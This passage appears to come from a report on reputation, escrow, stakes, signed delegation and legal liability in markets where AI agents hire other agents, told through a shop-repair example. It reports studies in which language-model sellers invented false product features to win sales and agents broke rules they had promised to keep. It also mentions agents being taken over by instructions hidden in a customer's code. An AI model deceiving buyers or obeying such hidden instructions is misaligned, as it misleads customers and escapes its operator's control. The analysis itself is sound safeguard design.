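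Honest newcomers bear most of the loss. If a share α of the players leaves each round and newcomers take their places, the average gain per round is 1 − α / (2 − α). If one player in ten leaves, the average is 0.95 instead of 1. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other convention does noticeably better in a large population where a few players make mistakes or cheat out of malice. Distrusting newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated would help little, because in a large group somebody cheats in nearly every round.

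A newcomer can also pay dues by charging low prices, and C's dues would be high. C has no record, so an assistant that uses the Beta score gives it an even chance of success. To look as cheap as A on the original $4 repair, C would have to pay the shop $4.82 to take its first job and $1.49 to take its second. If both succeeded, it could charge 18 cents for the third. B would face the same terms each time it came back under a new name. Dues of about $6 would deter a provider that gains a few dollars from a bad patch, but not one that can steal hundreds.

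A registry could charge every new identity an entry fee instead. Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee high enough to deter rich cheats would also exclude honest players who can't afford it. They prefer "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An intermediary checks who each person is and certifies only one name per person in each market, using a form of encryption that prevents it from learning which name it has certified. In their model, this restores nearly full cooperation without exposing anyone's identity. For AI agents, the intermediary would also have to stop an operator from founding a second company and applying again.

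### How a better record can make theft more tempting

In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli model an agent that, in each period, either works honestly and chooses how much effort to make, or steals part of what customers have entrusted to it and continues with a damaged reputation or a new identity. They describe its reputation by two numbers between 0 and 1, the level of its ratings and the depth of the record behind them. Both attract business, and high ratings attract more when the record is deep.

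| Quantity in the model | Symbol | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| Money that customers entrust to the agent per period | v | $1,000 |
| Fee for honest work | f | 5% of v |
| Share that the agent can steal | θ | 80% of v |
| Cost of a new identity | κᴿ | $20 |
| Stake that the agent loses if it steals | κˢ | none at first |
| Value now of a dollar next period (the discount factor) | β | 0.90 or 0.95 |

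A better record raises the agent's future fees, but it also raises the amount it can steal now. When reputation changes slowly and there is no stake, the temptation grows with the record if

θ > f / (1 − β)

The right-hand side is the value today of all future fees on one dollar of business per period. With a 5% fee and a discount factor of 0.9, those fees are worth 50 cents. If the agent can steal 80 cents of each dollar, more business makes theft more attractive. With a discount factor of 0.95, the fees are worth a dollar, so more business makes theft less attractive.

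The example simplifies the model by assuming that the agent's business stays at $1,000 per period as long as it is honest, that it earns nothing after cheating, that good work costs it nothing, and that nobody sues its operator. Stealing brings in $800, but the agent pays $20 for a new identity and loses the $50 fee, so cheating leaves it $730 better off in the current period.

| | Discount factor 0.90 | Discount factor 0.95 |
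|---|---|---|
| Gain from stealing now | $730 | $730 |
| Value of the future fees it gives up | $450 | $950 |
| More profitable choice | Steal | Stay honest |

The impatient agent would have stayed honest while it was small. With $50 of business per period, it could steal $40 and keep $20 after buying a new identity, which is less than the $25 that a lifetime of honest fees would be worth. Theft becomes more profitable than honesty at about $67 of business per period. Until then, a buyer who looked only at the agent's record would see only honest work.

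An operator may be impatient for ordinary business reasons. A 10% chance each period that its business will close has the same effect on this calculation as a discount factor of 0.9. An operator that expects to lose its customers to a better AI model within months has little reason to protect its reputation.

A stake changes the result. The agent deposits money in proportion to its business and forfeits it if it steals. Suppose the deposit costs the agent 2% of its value per period to lock up. With a stake of 35%, stealing leaves the impatient agent with $800 − $350 − $20 = $430. Honest work earns it $50 − $7 = $43 per period, which is worth $430 in total. The agent is therefore indifferent at 35%, and a larger stake keeps it honest.

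### When a cheat can come back

So far we have assumed that the agent earns nothing after cheating. Suppose instead that a new identity immediately attracts $200 of business per period. The agent can steal $160, pay $20 for another identity, and repeat this every period. Without a stake, patience no longer keeps the agent honest, because a patient agent also values its future thefts more. With a discount factor of 0.95, the thefts are worth $3,440, compared with $1,000 for honest work.

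The table shows the stake at which an agent with $1,000 of business is indifferent between the two, using the model's formula for reputations that hardly change.

| Business that a new identity attracts per period | Impatient agent (0.90) | Patient agent (0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | No stake needed |
| $50 | 37% | 10% |
| $200 | 59% | 55% |
| $1,000 | 74% | 74% |

These stakes keep the established agent honest, but they may be too low for its replacement. An agent that attracts only $200 per period has less to lose, so it would need a stake of 66%.

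This is a drawback of giving newcomers a chance, which a market must do if C is ever to build a record. Small trial jobs add little to the temptation to cheat. Sending each new identity $50 of business instead of nothing raises the impatient agent's required stake by only two percentage points. The danger comes from registries where a new identity quickly attracts large jobs, and fake reviews can make that happen.

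### What the full model adds

The formula assumes that reputation barely moves, so the three researchers also solved the full model by computer. They let the agent steal 70% of its business and earn a 6% fee, then checked whether theft paid at 90,000 combinations of rating level and record depth. Larger stakes and more patience generally reduced the number of combinations where it did. In one set of runs, they raised the stake in steps from zero to 30% of the agent's business, and eventually theft didn't pay at any combination.

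When each period's results made up 0.1% of the agent's reputation, the formula almost exactly matched the full solution. At 10% to 20%, the two diverged. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide for an agent with a long, slowly changing record, but a poor one for a score like Cairn's, where ratings lose half their weight in three days.

Theft was also profitable in fewer cases when the agent had to restart under a new name than when it could keep its old name with a lower rating, because restarting erases the depth of its record as well as its rating. In the model, the agent can't choose between these outcomes. A real operator could, and would probably keep the old name if few buyers heard about the theft.

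*Tempting the Agent* proves that a larger stake never increases the effort of an agent that always stays honest, and can reduce it, because the cost of the locked money makes extra business less profitable. Effort also tends to rise with the depth of the agent's record and to fall as its rating rises, because it has less to gain from further improvement. The researchers exclude cases where the cost of the locked money exceeds the fee, but suggest that a stake that large might make theft attractive again.

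### Escrow and the evaluator

Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a standard way to hold payments in escrow on a blockchain. It is still a draft.

Suppose the shop's assistant hires A through such a program. It describes the job, sets a deadline and names an evaluator that it cannot change later. The two sides agree on a price of $4, and the assistant deposits the money, which it cannot then withdraw on its own. This protects A once it has started work. A submits a reference to its patch. If the evaluator approves, the program pays A the $4, minus any fees. If the evaluator rejects the work, or the deadline passes without a decision, the money goes back to the shop.

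The outcome therefore depends on the evaluator. The draft acknowledges that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject work arbitrarily, and provides no way to appeal. An evaluator can also hurt A by doing nothing until the deadline. For high-value jobs, Crapis and colleagues recommend using reputation or stakes to keep evaluators honest. But a highly rated evaluator attracts larger jobs, so it faces the same temptation to cheat as a highly rated provider.

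Fees can also bias the evaluator toward approving bad work. In the sample program published with *ERC-8183*, the evaluator can receive a percentage of the payment when it approves a job, while a rejection returns the whole payment to the buyer. An evaluator with no other income from the job therefore earns nothing by catching bad work. Developers in the standard's forum thread have deployed a test service that charges a fixed fee per evaluation, which would remove the bias if the evaluator also collects the fee for rejections. The service did not yet require evaluators to put up a stake.

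The buyer can act as its own evaluator, which saves a fee but lets the buyer take a good patch and still reject it. The evaluator can also be a program that checks a mathematical proof or combines outside signals. CryptoSlate, a trade publication, lists cryptographic proofs and secure hardware among the ways to support an evaluator's judgment, but says none is a settled standard for this kind of commerce.

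A lenient evaluator protects the shop little, because B still gets paid for most of its bad patches. Escrow also covers only the price of the patch. If a patch passes its tests and later costs the shop $20 in refunds, the shop has already paid for it. A malicious patch that diverted a day's revenue could cost the shop far more.

### Stakes and independent checks

A stake can cover more than the price because it stays in place after the provider is paid. But it has to be large enough to match what the provider could steal. A deposit of 35% of A's $4 price would be $1.40, which wouldn't deter a provider with access to the shop's revenue.

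A deposit also works only if someone can prove the theft. If the impatient agent in the example had only a 50% chance of forfeiting its deposit, the required deposit would rise from 35% to 93%, even if the agent still lost all its future business. Each dollar deposited would then deter half as much but cost honest agents the same. At 35%, locking up the money costs the agent $7 of every $50 it earns in fees, which it will try to pass on to its customers. A new provider like C may not have the money for a deposit.

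Repeating the work is one way to catch a cheat. If the shop paid a second agent of A's standard to redo every repair, the cost would double to $8. Checking one job in ten at random would add an average of 40 cents per job. But a cheat would escape detection nine times in ten, so the penalty would have to be at least ten times the gain to deter cheating. For a provider that saved 30 cents by secretly using a cheaper model, that would be $3. Repetition works best for jobs with a single right answer, since two correct patches can look quite different.

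If secure hardware is sound, it can prove which program did the work. This would expose a provider that had secretly switched models. It would not help with B, which could prove that it ran the program it advertised and still fail four times in ten.

### Putting less money at risk at once

Customers can reduce the amount an agent could steal instead of raising the penalty. In the example, honest work is worth $500 to the impatient agent. Stealing is no more profitable than honest work if the agent can never reach more than $650 at a time, because 80% of $650, minus $20 for a new identity, is $500. Customers could stay under this limit by paying the $1,000 in two equal instalments and releasing the second only after checking the work done with the first.

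Paying in two stages would mean checking the work twice, and some jobs have no useful halfway point. By the last instalment, the agent also has less to lose on that job. ERC-8183 doesn't suit staged payments well because each job has one deposit and one decision. A contributor to the forum thread on *ERC-8183* proposed linking two jobs for tasks such as investments, where the provider opens a position and closes it later. Friedman and Resnick found that starting newcomers with small sums was less efficient than charging them dues, because dues pass money to the veterans, while small starts reduce what both sides gain.

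A simpler safeguard is a spending cap, where the shop's assistant refuses to have more than $5 outstanding with any provider, whatever its score. This limits how much the shop can lose in direct payments, even if the risk to its reputation doesn't deter the provider. The cap does little to discourage theft, though, because one customer can't see how much the others have entrusted to the same provider. If ten customers each allow $100, the provider could still take $1,000.

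### AgentValve

*AgentValve* describes a payment system that limits the total money at risk. The system records how much money each agent is prepared to risk on each other agent. A program on a blockchain approves a payment only if a chain of agents connects the payer to the payee and every limit along it is large enough to cover the payment.

Suppose the shop has a limit of $10 for the code-testing service it uses, and that service has a limit of $6 for B. The shop can pay B at most $6 through this chain. When it pays B $1.50, the program reserves $1.50 on both links, so nobody else can use the same trust while the job is unresolved. What happens next depends on the shop's feedback:

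- If it is positive, the program releases the $1.50 on both links and gives the shop a new direct limit of $1.50 for B.
- Neutral feedback, or none before the deadline, releases the reservation and changes nothing else.
- After negative feedback, the program permanently cuts both limits by $1.50, to $8.50 and $4.50.

B's operator can create thousands of fake agents that give one another huge limits, but every payment from an honest buyer still has to cross a link from an honest agent to one of the operator's agents. At any moment, honest agents can have no more at risk with the whole group than the total capacity of those links.

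New providers get their first link by paying a fee they can't recover. A provider that pays $5 receives a $5 limit from one of a few agents that the system trusts from the start, if that agent has enough budget left. The fee works much like Friedman and Resnick's dues. Ten fake providers that split a $5 fee get $5 of trust in total.

The researchers built a test network from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026, with 1,055 agents and 1,628 links. They added up to 10,000 fake identities behind a group of agents treated as dishonest. Under two simpler rules, which set spending limits from the number or value of positive reviews, the money at risk grew in proportion to the number of fakes. Under AgentValve, it stayed at the original limit. This confirms that the software behaves as proved, but it doesn't show how often real buyers would lose money.

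The protection blocks many legitimate payments. AgentValve approved 50 out of 100 sample payments of up to about $12 when it could combine up to eight chains of up to ten links each. Of the 50 it rejected, 44 would have failed under any limits on the chains because the network didn't contain enough trust. In a simulated network with 8,192 agents and many more links, it approved all of the sample payments. A young market would therefore have the most trouble using it.

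Approving a payment over one direct link costs between $0.04 and $0.21 on Ethereum. A payment that needs eight separate chains of eight links would cost about $0.67 to $3.36, which could exceed B's price. Even the lowest fee is too high for many x402 payments, most of which are for less than ten cents. But direct links should be common among regular customers, since 87% of the transfers in the Ethereum data went to someone the sender had paid before.

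Dishonest buyers can also attack the system by giving honest providers bad feedback, which destroys the limits along the chain. The design caps this damage at a multiple of what the attacker has paid honest agents, and the multiple depends on the maximum chain length. With chains of up to eight links, the cap is seven times the amount paid, and the damage averaged 3.6 times that amount in attacks tested on the Ethereum network. A buyer can do harm more cheaply by paying and then withholding feedback, which ties up other people's trust until the deadline.

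AgentValve's main limitation is that it caps the money at risk at one moment, not the total losses over time. If the shop discovers a bad patch only after the deadline, the program has already released the reservation, and B can cheat someone else with the same trust. Positive feedback also raises the cap, so an agent can do $1,000 of honest work, collect up to $1,000 in new limits and then steal. The agent has to earn that trust from real customers, but in Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli's model, earned trust is what tempts the agent to cheat.

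### Penalties when nobody can check the truth

A stake or a refund requires someone to decide whether the provider cheated. Often the only evidence is that some customers are unhappy. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a penalty based only on complaints and tests it on AI agents that write product listings and can invent features to win sales.

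The platform subtracts this amount from a seller's reputation after each round:

penalty = c × (1 + λr) × (D − τ), or zero if D is below τ

D is the share of buyers who complain, r is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall strength of the penalty. The threshold τ allows for the complaints that even an honest seller gets by mistake. The term λr makes the penalty harsher for well-rated sellers, on the assumption that buyers trust them more and so complain less when misled. The platform must also assume how much less these buyers complain, because it never learns which buyers were misled and so cannot work this out from the complaints.

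With the values used in the experiments (τ of about 7.5% and λ of about 3.6), complaints from 5% of buyers don't lower a seller's reputation. If 10% complain, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 64% more reputation than one with a reputation of 0.5. Sellers also regain a little reputation each round, so they can recover from one bad round.

Yang and colleagues built simulated markets with 30 sellers each from real product catalogs. They used four language models, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. Telling the models to be honest did not work. Under competitive pressure, between 63% and 80% of the features they added were false. Given an honest listing and one with invented features, AI buyers chose the false one at least 80% of the time.

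The complaint penalty gave the best overall result for all four models, counting both misled buyers and honest sellers' lost sales. Honest sellers kept all their sales, compared with 96% under a Beta score, 91% under a flat penalty and 89% under the same penalty without the threshold. Buyers benefited partly because dishonest sellers lost reputation and so sold less, even if they kept lying.

A perfectly calculating seller could lie just enough to keep its complaints at the threshold. In the standard setup, this would mislead about 2% of buyers. The figure rises to 12.5% if satisfied buyers complain by mistake four times as often, and the method fails when real complaints look no different from mistaken ones. The language models were much worse at exploiting the threshold. When told to try, they lied too much and lost their reputation, but still misled 24% to 35% of buyers.

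This approach would suit the shop's repairs, where the shop may learn of a bad patch only when customers ask for refunds. But in the simulation, the complaints came from actual buyers. On an open registry, B's operator could file complaints against A as easily as it can write fake reviews, so the platform would first have to check that each complaint came from a customer. Yang and colleagues leave the study of colluding groups of sellers to future work.

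### Buying someone else's good name

A provider can also buy a good record, because the owner of an identity under Ethereum's ERC-8004 standard can sell it along with its past ratings. The standard also lets an owner delegate management of the agent, including changes to its registration file, so the agent's jobs could start going to someone else without a change of owner.

In the example with $1,000 of business per period, the name is worth up to $800 to a thief who plans to use it once. It is worth $1,000 to an honest buyer who has a discount factor of 0.95 and can do the work as well as the seller did. An impatient owner who would gain $780 by stealing could therefore do better by selling to someone patient. But if all the honest buyers are as impatient as the seller, the name is worth only $500 to them, and the thief outbids them.

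Economists had already found arguments for and against letting sellers trade their names. Friedman and Resnick cite two models by Steven Tadelis. In one, names pass from more skilled sellers to less skilled ones, which makes a good name less informative but not worthless. In the other, the chance to sell a name gives its owner a reason to behave well until leaving the market.

The shop's assistant can check the blockchain for a recent transfer and count the older ratings at a quarter of their weight, as it might after a change of model. Ignoring the older ratings would protect it better against thieves, but would also destroy the agent's resale value, which gives departing owners a reason to stay honest. Neither rule works if an operator sells its whole company or hands over the agent's private key, because the token stays in the same wallet.

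### Whether incentives work on AI agents

These calculations all assume that the provider wants money and knows how to get it. But an AI agent's behavior comes from its training and instructions, so it may not respond to a penalty at all.

Yang and colleagues compared sellers that lost reputation when buyers complained with sellers whose reputation stayed high whatever they did. The penalty alone barely changed how much the models lied. The researchers then added a short note to the seller's instructions whenever its score fell. The note told the seller to reconsider what might have caused the loss, but did not mention honesty. When the note stayed in place for the rest of the run, the share of false features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A neutral note added at the same moments had almost no effect, so the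 models were not simply reacting to an interruption.

Explaining the penalty in advance worked less well. The models then often wrote that they should correct themselves, but about half the features they added were still false. Similarly, the models that Kang and colleagues tested broke workplace rules they had promised to follow. Agents that misjudge their own success rates, as those in MarketBench did, would also struggle to work out whether cheating benefits them.

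Other evidence supports the economic theory. In the AI-Work labor market, agents trained more when their pay depended on the quality of their work. The theory probably describes operators better than it describes agents, since an operator can respond to a penalty even if its model ignores it. The operator chooses the model, writes its instructions and sees the revenue, so if it loses sales, it has a reason to add a note like the one Yang and colleagues used or switch to a more honest model.

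A penalty cannot deter misconduct that A's operator didn't choose. An attacker may take over A with instructions hidden in a customer's code, or an update may make A's model careless, even if the operator had every reason to prevent both. A stake would then help compensate customers, but it would not have prevented the harm. Instalments and spending caps would still limit customers' losses, because they work regardless of why an agent misbehaves.

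## Recording the choice and deciding who answers for it

Spending caps and deposits limit what a bad provider can take, but some losses have little to do with payment. Suppose the shop's assistant hires B for $1.50 and sends it the payment code and a log of the double charges, which contains the names, addresses and orders of 2,000 customers. B writes a patch, pays a fourth agent, D, to test it, and forwards D everything it received. D saves the files in an online folder that anyone can open. The patch works, but a stranger downloads the log, and the shop spends $3,000 investigating the leak and writing to its customers.

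### Who might answer for the leak

The law does not treat an AI agent as a person, so nobody can sue one. Any claim has to be made against the people or companies behind it, and here there are six possible defendants.

| Party | What it knew | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| The shop | It had asked for a repair costing up to $5 | Told the assistant not to share customer data |
| The assistant's operator | What the assistant sent, and the rule it used to choose B | Removed the customer data, or blocked onward hiring by default |
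| The registry | Who had listed B | Little, unless someone had complained about B |
| The scorer | That 70 of B's 80 ratings came from wallets with one source of funds | Given those ratings less weight |
| B's operator | That B had hired D, and what it had sent | Had B send D only the patch |
| D's operator | Where D stored its files | Closed the folder |

D's operator made the last mistake, but the shop has no contract with it and may not know its name. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind proposal, that liability should follow the chain of contracts. The shop would claim from B's operator, which could not excuse itself by blaming its subcontractor, D's operator. B's operator would then claim from D's.

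EU data protection law works similarly. A company that handles personal data for the shop needs the shop's written authorization before it brings in another company, and it remains fully liable to the shop if the other company fails to protect the data. Who answers to the shop therefore depends on whose name the assistant uses when it hires B. If it hires B in the shop's name, B's operator answers to the shop directly. If the assistant's operator hires B in its own name, that operator may have to answer for both B and D. The customers dealt only with the shop and will probably complain to it first.

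The scorer's mistake also contributed, since the assistant would have hired A if the scorer had discounted the fake ratings. But the score predicted whether repairs would work, not whether customer data would be safe, and A might have hired D too. The case for holding the scorer responsible is therefore weaker than the case against B's operator, which chose D and decided what to send.

Winning a claim doesn't guarantee full payment. If B's terms limit its liability to the price of the job, the shop recovers $1.50. If the terms set no limit but B's operator has only $200 and can recover only $500 from D's operator, the shop gets at most $700 and bears the other $2,300.

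### What a record of the choice must hold

The shop can make these claims only if it can show what happened. A week later, the registry may rank its entries differently, B may have a new score, and B's operator may have rewritten its listing. The assistant therefore has to save what it saw when it made the choice. An entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and job | December 1, 2026, 14:03; job 7731, repair of duplicate charges |
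| Acting for | The shop, through its assistant, version 4.1 |
| Candidates, in the order shown | B, A, C and two others, which did not respond |
| Scores at that moment | A: 0.94 from 100 ratings. B: 0.94 from 80. C: 0.50 from none |
| Bids | A: $4.00. B: $1.50. C: $2.50 |
| Rule applied | Lowest price plus $20 times the chance of failure |
| Result | A: $5.18. B: $2.72. C: $12.50. Hired B |
| Authority granted | Read the payment module and the log until 15:03 |
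| Onward hiring | No rule set. B reported hiring D at 14:11 |
| Attached | Copies of the listings, ratings and signed bids |

An investigator can use this entry to repeat the calculation. If the 70 ratings that share a source of funds are counted as a single rating, B's expected cost rises from $2.72 to $9.19, so the rule would have picked A. The rule was therefore sound, but one of its inputs was false. The entry also shows that the assistant gave B the log and set no rule on onward hiring, neither of which was the scorer's fault.

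The assistant could also save its own explanation of why it chose B, but that is weaker evidence because it may not match the model's real reasoning. A record of the order in which the candidates appeared is more useful, since the company can rerun the choice with a different order to see whether position decided it.

The assistant's operator keeps this record and might want to change it after a leak. Each entry can include a hash of the previous one, so that changing an old entry visibly breaks its link to the next. The operator could still rewrite the whole log, so it should send the latest hash to the shop or another outsider every day. B's signature on its bid also prevents B's operator from later denying the price or terms it offered.

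Tomašev and colleagues sketch such a signed bid, with the agent's identifier, an estimated cost of $5, an estimated duration of 300 seconds, a privacy guarantee, a deposit of 50 cents and an expiry date. The privacy guarantee would matter most in this case because it would give the shop a specific promise to hold B to. The deposit would cover one six-thousandth of the shop's loss.

### Signed delegation chains

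The record shows what the assistant allowed, but D also needs to prove that it may read the shop's files. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a digital credential for this purpose. A human owner signs a statement that names the agent and lists its permissions and their start and end times. The owner can revoke the credential early if the agent misbehaves.

Such statements can form a chain, with each agent passing on only part of its own authority. For the shop's repair, a careful chain would look like this:

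| Link | May read | May hire others | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop to assistant | Payment module and log | Yes | 18:00 |
| Assistant to B | Payment module | For testing only | 15:03 |
| B to D | The patched file | No | 14:30 |

When D asks the shop's server for a file, it presents all three statements. The server checks that each signature is valid, that each statement was issued by the agent named in the previous one, that no statement grants more than the one before it, and that nobody has revoked any of them. If D asks for the log, the server refuses.

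Tomašev and colleagues suggest building such permissions on an existing kind of access token called a macaroon, which any holder can restrict further but not widen. It uses a function H that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The server starts with a secret key k and computes

s₁ = H(k, "job 7731")

s₂ = H(s₁, "payment module only")

The assistant gives B the two pieces of text and s₂. B can add a restriction for D by computing s₃ = H(s₂, "patched file only") and passing on s₃ with all three texts. D can't remove the last restriction because it would need s₂, which it can't work out from s₃. The server has k, so it can repeat the calculation and check that the result matches. But a macaroon doesn't show who added each restriction, so the shop would still need signed statements to prove that B hired D.

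Neither method would necessarily have stopped the leak. They control what the shop's server hands out, but B already had a copy of the log and could send it to D without going through the server. The only reliable protection was to withhold the log from B, or to replace the customers' details with invented ones before sharing it.

The shop also has to learn what D did. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B monitor D and sign a report on its work, which the assistant checks instead of monitoring D itself. But B has a reason to leave out anything that makes it look careless. Rauba and colleagues similarly object that monitoring in general assumes the supervisor can check the work with little effort and the agents have no incentive to distort what they reveal. Tomašev and colleagues would have an independent party certify B's monitoring. This would help if B's methods were poor, but less if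 B followed sound methods and left something out of its report.

### Tying an agent to a legal person

To make a claim, the shop also needs a name and address, which a signature alone doesn't provide. One solution is for a trusted issuer, such as a company register, to sign a credential saying that a particular company controls B's key. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests giving each agent an identifier that works across platforms and attaching such credentials to it. It distinguishes between throwaway identifiers for agents that do one small task and lasting ones for agents with more at stake.

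According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *European business wallets*, the EU's proposed wallets would let a company prove its identity online, sign documents and delegate legal authority to representatives. B's operator could use one to confirm that it is responsible for B. The proposal is not yet law, but the Council, which represents the EU's member states, has adopted a negotiating position.

The main objection to naming the company behind every agent is privacy. Like verifying reviewers, it would make it easier to see who buys what from whom. Individual developers would have to give up their anonymity to sell a one-cent data service, and some have good reasons to hide their names from their governments or employers.

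One reply is to give B's operator an anonymous credential, like those proposed for reviewers. The identity provider that issued it would reveal the operator's name only if a court or an agreed arbitrator ordered it to. Another is to ask for identity only when the job is risky enough. The assistant could buy a weather forecast from an anonymous agent but refuse to send payment code to one. But the identity provider becomes an attractive target for hackers, and a small job can turn out to be risky, as this one did. Even a verified name may belong to a shell company with only $200 to pay damages.

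### Limits the shop can set beforehand

The shop can't vet B or D, but it can decide what any provider may do. Five kinds of limit cover most of what matters:

| Limit | A sensible setting for the shop | Effect on the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $5 per job and $50 per day | None, since B charged $1.50 |
| Permitted data | Code and invented test records only | Prevents it |
| Minimum checks | A working address for small purchases; a verified company and a test job for anything that touches payment code | Might exclude B |
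| Onward hiring | Forbidden unless the assistant agrees | Prevents it if B obeys, and otherwise strengthens the shop's claim |
| Human approval | Any job that uses customer data or that nobody can undo | Gives someone a chance to stop it |

Most products make it easy to set a dollar limit, but here the price was a poor guide to the risk. If the shop required approval only above $3, its assistant would ask before hiring A, at $4, but would hire B without asking.

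Requiring approval for every purchase would be expensive. If each check takes a minute of an employee's time, at 50 cents a minute, checking 200 purchases a day would cost $100. If only four involve customer data or irreversible actions, checking just those would cost $2.

People also stop paying attention when they have to approve too much. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. This doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests may have been harmless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without asking for permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. They seem to watch the agent and step in instead of approving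 each step. That can work for an agent on the user's own screen, but it's much harder when the assistant hires another agent within seconds.

Earlier evidence from phones is more discouraging. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) found that 17% of participants paid attention to an app's permissions while installing it. In a separate survey, only 3% correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Neither Anthropic nor Felt and colleagues studied limits on hiring other agents, but their results suggest that a settings page alone will not protect most users.

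The assistant's operator should therefore choose safe defaults, such as sharing no customer data and allowing no onward hiring. When approval is necessary, the request should include "B will receive the records of 2,000 customers", not just "Hire B for $1.50?". Otherwise the employee who clicks "yes" may take the blame for a risk that the screen did not show. Tomašev and colleagues warn against using people to absorb liability when they have no real control.

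### The Google DeepMind proposals

The two DeepMind papers combine many of these ideas into plans for whole markets. *Virtual Agent Economies* argues for designing agent markets deliberately, with credentials for agents, software that monitors transactions, and regulators that can revoke the credentials. It raises the possibility of making it illegal to deal with unregistered agents. It also proposes that markets trace credit back along the chain, so that every agent that contributed to a result gets a share. The same trace would help to assign blame.

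Tomašev and colleagues focus on the individual handover. They propose splitting a task until each part has a result somebody can check, and agreeing on the checks before work begins. For long chains of delegation, they propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority.

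In the shop's case, B would reach a firebreak before hiring D. Suppose one such job in 10,000 leads to a $3,000 leak. Accepting liability would then cost B's operator an average of 30 cents per job, a fifth of B's price. This would give the operator a reason to choose D carefully or to test the patch itself. But an operator with only $200 could accept liability and then fail to pay, so a firebreak must require insurance or a deposit. The alternative is to ask a person, which brings back the problem of too many requests. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this and would interrupt people only for uncertain or critical tasks.

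The proposals have other weaknesses:

- **Checking the result would have missed the leak.** B's patch passed its tests. The harm came from how D stored the files, which no test of the patch could reveal.
- **Trusted agents get more freedom.** Tomašev and colleagues would let agents with a high reputation work with little supervision. As the model in *Tempting the Agent* showed, a better record can also make theft more profitable.
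- **Open markets are harder to run than the paper suggests.** It expects central registries to scale badly and prefers decentralized markets with competing bids. The many empty listings on ERC-8004 show how hard it is to keep an open market usable.
- **Today's protocols don't support much of it.** The paper itself points out that A2A has no standard place for proof that an agent completed a task, and that MCP can't restrict a tool to certain operations. It describes A2A's agent cards as listing prices, but version 1.0 has no field for them.

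The paper also reports no experiments. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) tries to make the ideas more precise. Its software learns when to hand over authority, and it adds a formal method for dividing responsibility for an error among the agents in a chain. This method could help B's and D's operators agree on their shares of the responsibility, but a court would still apply the contracts and the law.

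### Holding registries and scorers to account

Registries and scorers decide which providers get work, but providers have few ways to challenge them. Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher, quoted in Tech Policy Press, argue that an AI tool that decides which sellers to favor becomes "a form of market infrastructure". The same could apply to a registry or scorer whose results thousands of assistants follow.

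Suppose B's operator gives A the 59 fake zeros described earlier, and a registry automatically removes any agent whose mean rating falls below 60. If A normally gets 20 jobs a day at $4 each from that registry, it loses $80 a day in revenue. Over a 30-day appeal, A loses $2,400, even if it wins.

A fair procedure would tell A why it lost its place and which ratings counted against it. Someone who did not make the original decision would review the case by a set deadline. In the meantime, the registry could keep A listed with a warning, unless A might be dangerous. If A won, the registry would have to send the correction to every directory that had copied its data. On ERC-8004, nobody can delete the fake ratings from the blockchain, so each scoring service would have to exclude them separately.

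The buyer needs protection too, so a scorer should disclose next to the score if it sells its own agents, charges for a better position or earns a fee on each sale. The shop can also test for bias by comparing the scores with its own results. If agents that pay the scorer have an average score of 0.90 but fix only 70% of the shop's bugs, while agents that don't pay average 0.80 and fix 85%, the shop should stop relying on that scorer.

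Publishing the whole scoring formula would make bias easier to find, but it would also help operators cheat. B's operator, for example, would know to fund each of its fake reviewers separately. But if the formula is secret, A can't tell whether its low score is a mistake, and nobody outside can tell whether the scorer favors agents it has ties to.

The best compromise depends on what makes cheating hard. A scorer can safely publish a rule like Anduin's public formula, because a fake provider still has to spend real money to get a high score. Rules that detect suspicious patterns work only while cheats don't know the patterns. For those, the scorer could publish the factors and their rough importance, keep the exact warning signs secret, and let an independent auditor see everything. A penalized provider should still learn which of its ratings the scorer rejected.

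### The law in December 2026

Few existing laws mention AI agents, but several could apply to parts of this market.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Most relevant content |
|---|---|---|
| EU Platform-to-Business Regulation | In force, with repeal under negotiation | Platforms explain their rankings and give reasons for removing a seller |
| EU Digital Services Act | In force | Platforms explain how they order content, and handle complaints |
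| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026 | Makers of defective software compensate people for certain harms |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed on November 11, 2026 | Rights for consumers who buy through an AI agent |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Voluntary guidance since January 2026 | Organisations limit what agents can do and remain accountable |
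| US work on agent identity | Concept paper from February 2026 | Possible standards for identifying and authorizing agents |

The 2019 Platform-to-Business Regulation requires platforms to describe the main factors in their rankings, explain why those factors matter more than others, and say whether sellers can pay for a better position. A platform that removes a seller must give reasons, normally 30 days in advance. Larger platforms also need an internal complaints system. Platforms need not disclose their algorithms or information that would help someone manipulate the results.

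But it applies only to platforms through which businesses offer goods or services to consumers. A registry that serves only business buyers, such as the shop, is outside it. A registry that also serves households might be covered, although it is untested whether an AI agent searching on a consumer's behalf counts as a consumer. An open blockchain registry may have no operator and no contract with the agents it lists, which makes the law even harder to apply.

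The European Commission has proposed repealing the Regulation as part of a package to simplify digital law. In their *Non-paper on the repeal of the P2B Regulation in the Digital omnibus*, Austria, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands support removing overlaps with other laws but warn that a full repeal would open loopholes. Göhsl (2026) points out that the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, relies on the Regulation's definitions. The Council of the EU's June draft mandate, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), still listed the Regulation for repeal. The Council announced its agreed position on October 21 in *Digital rulebook* (2026) but must still negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

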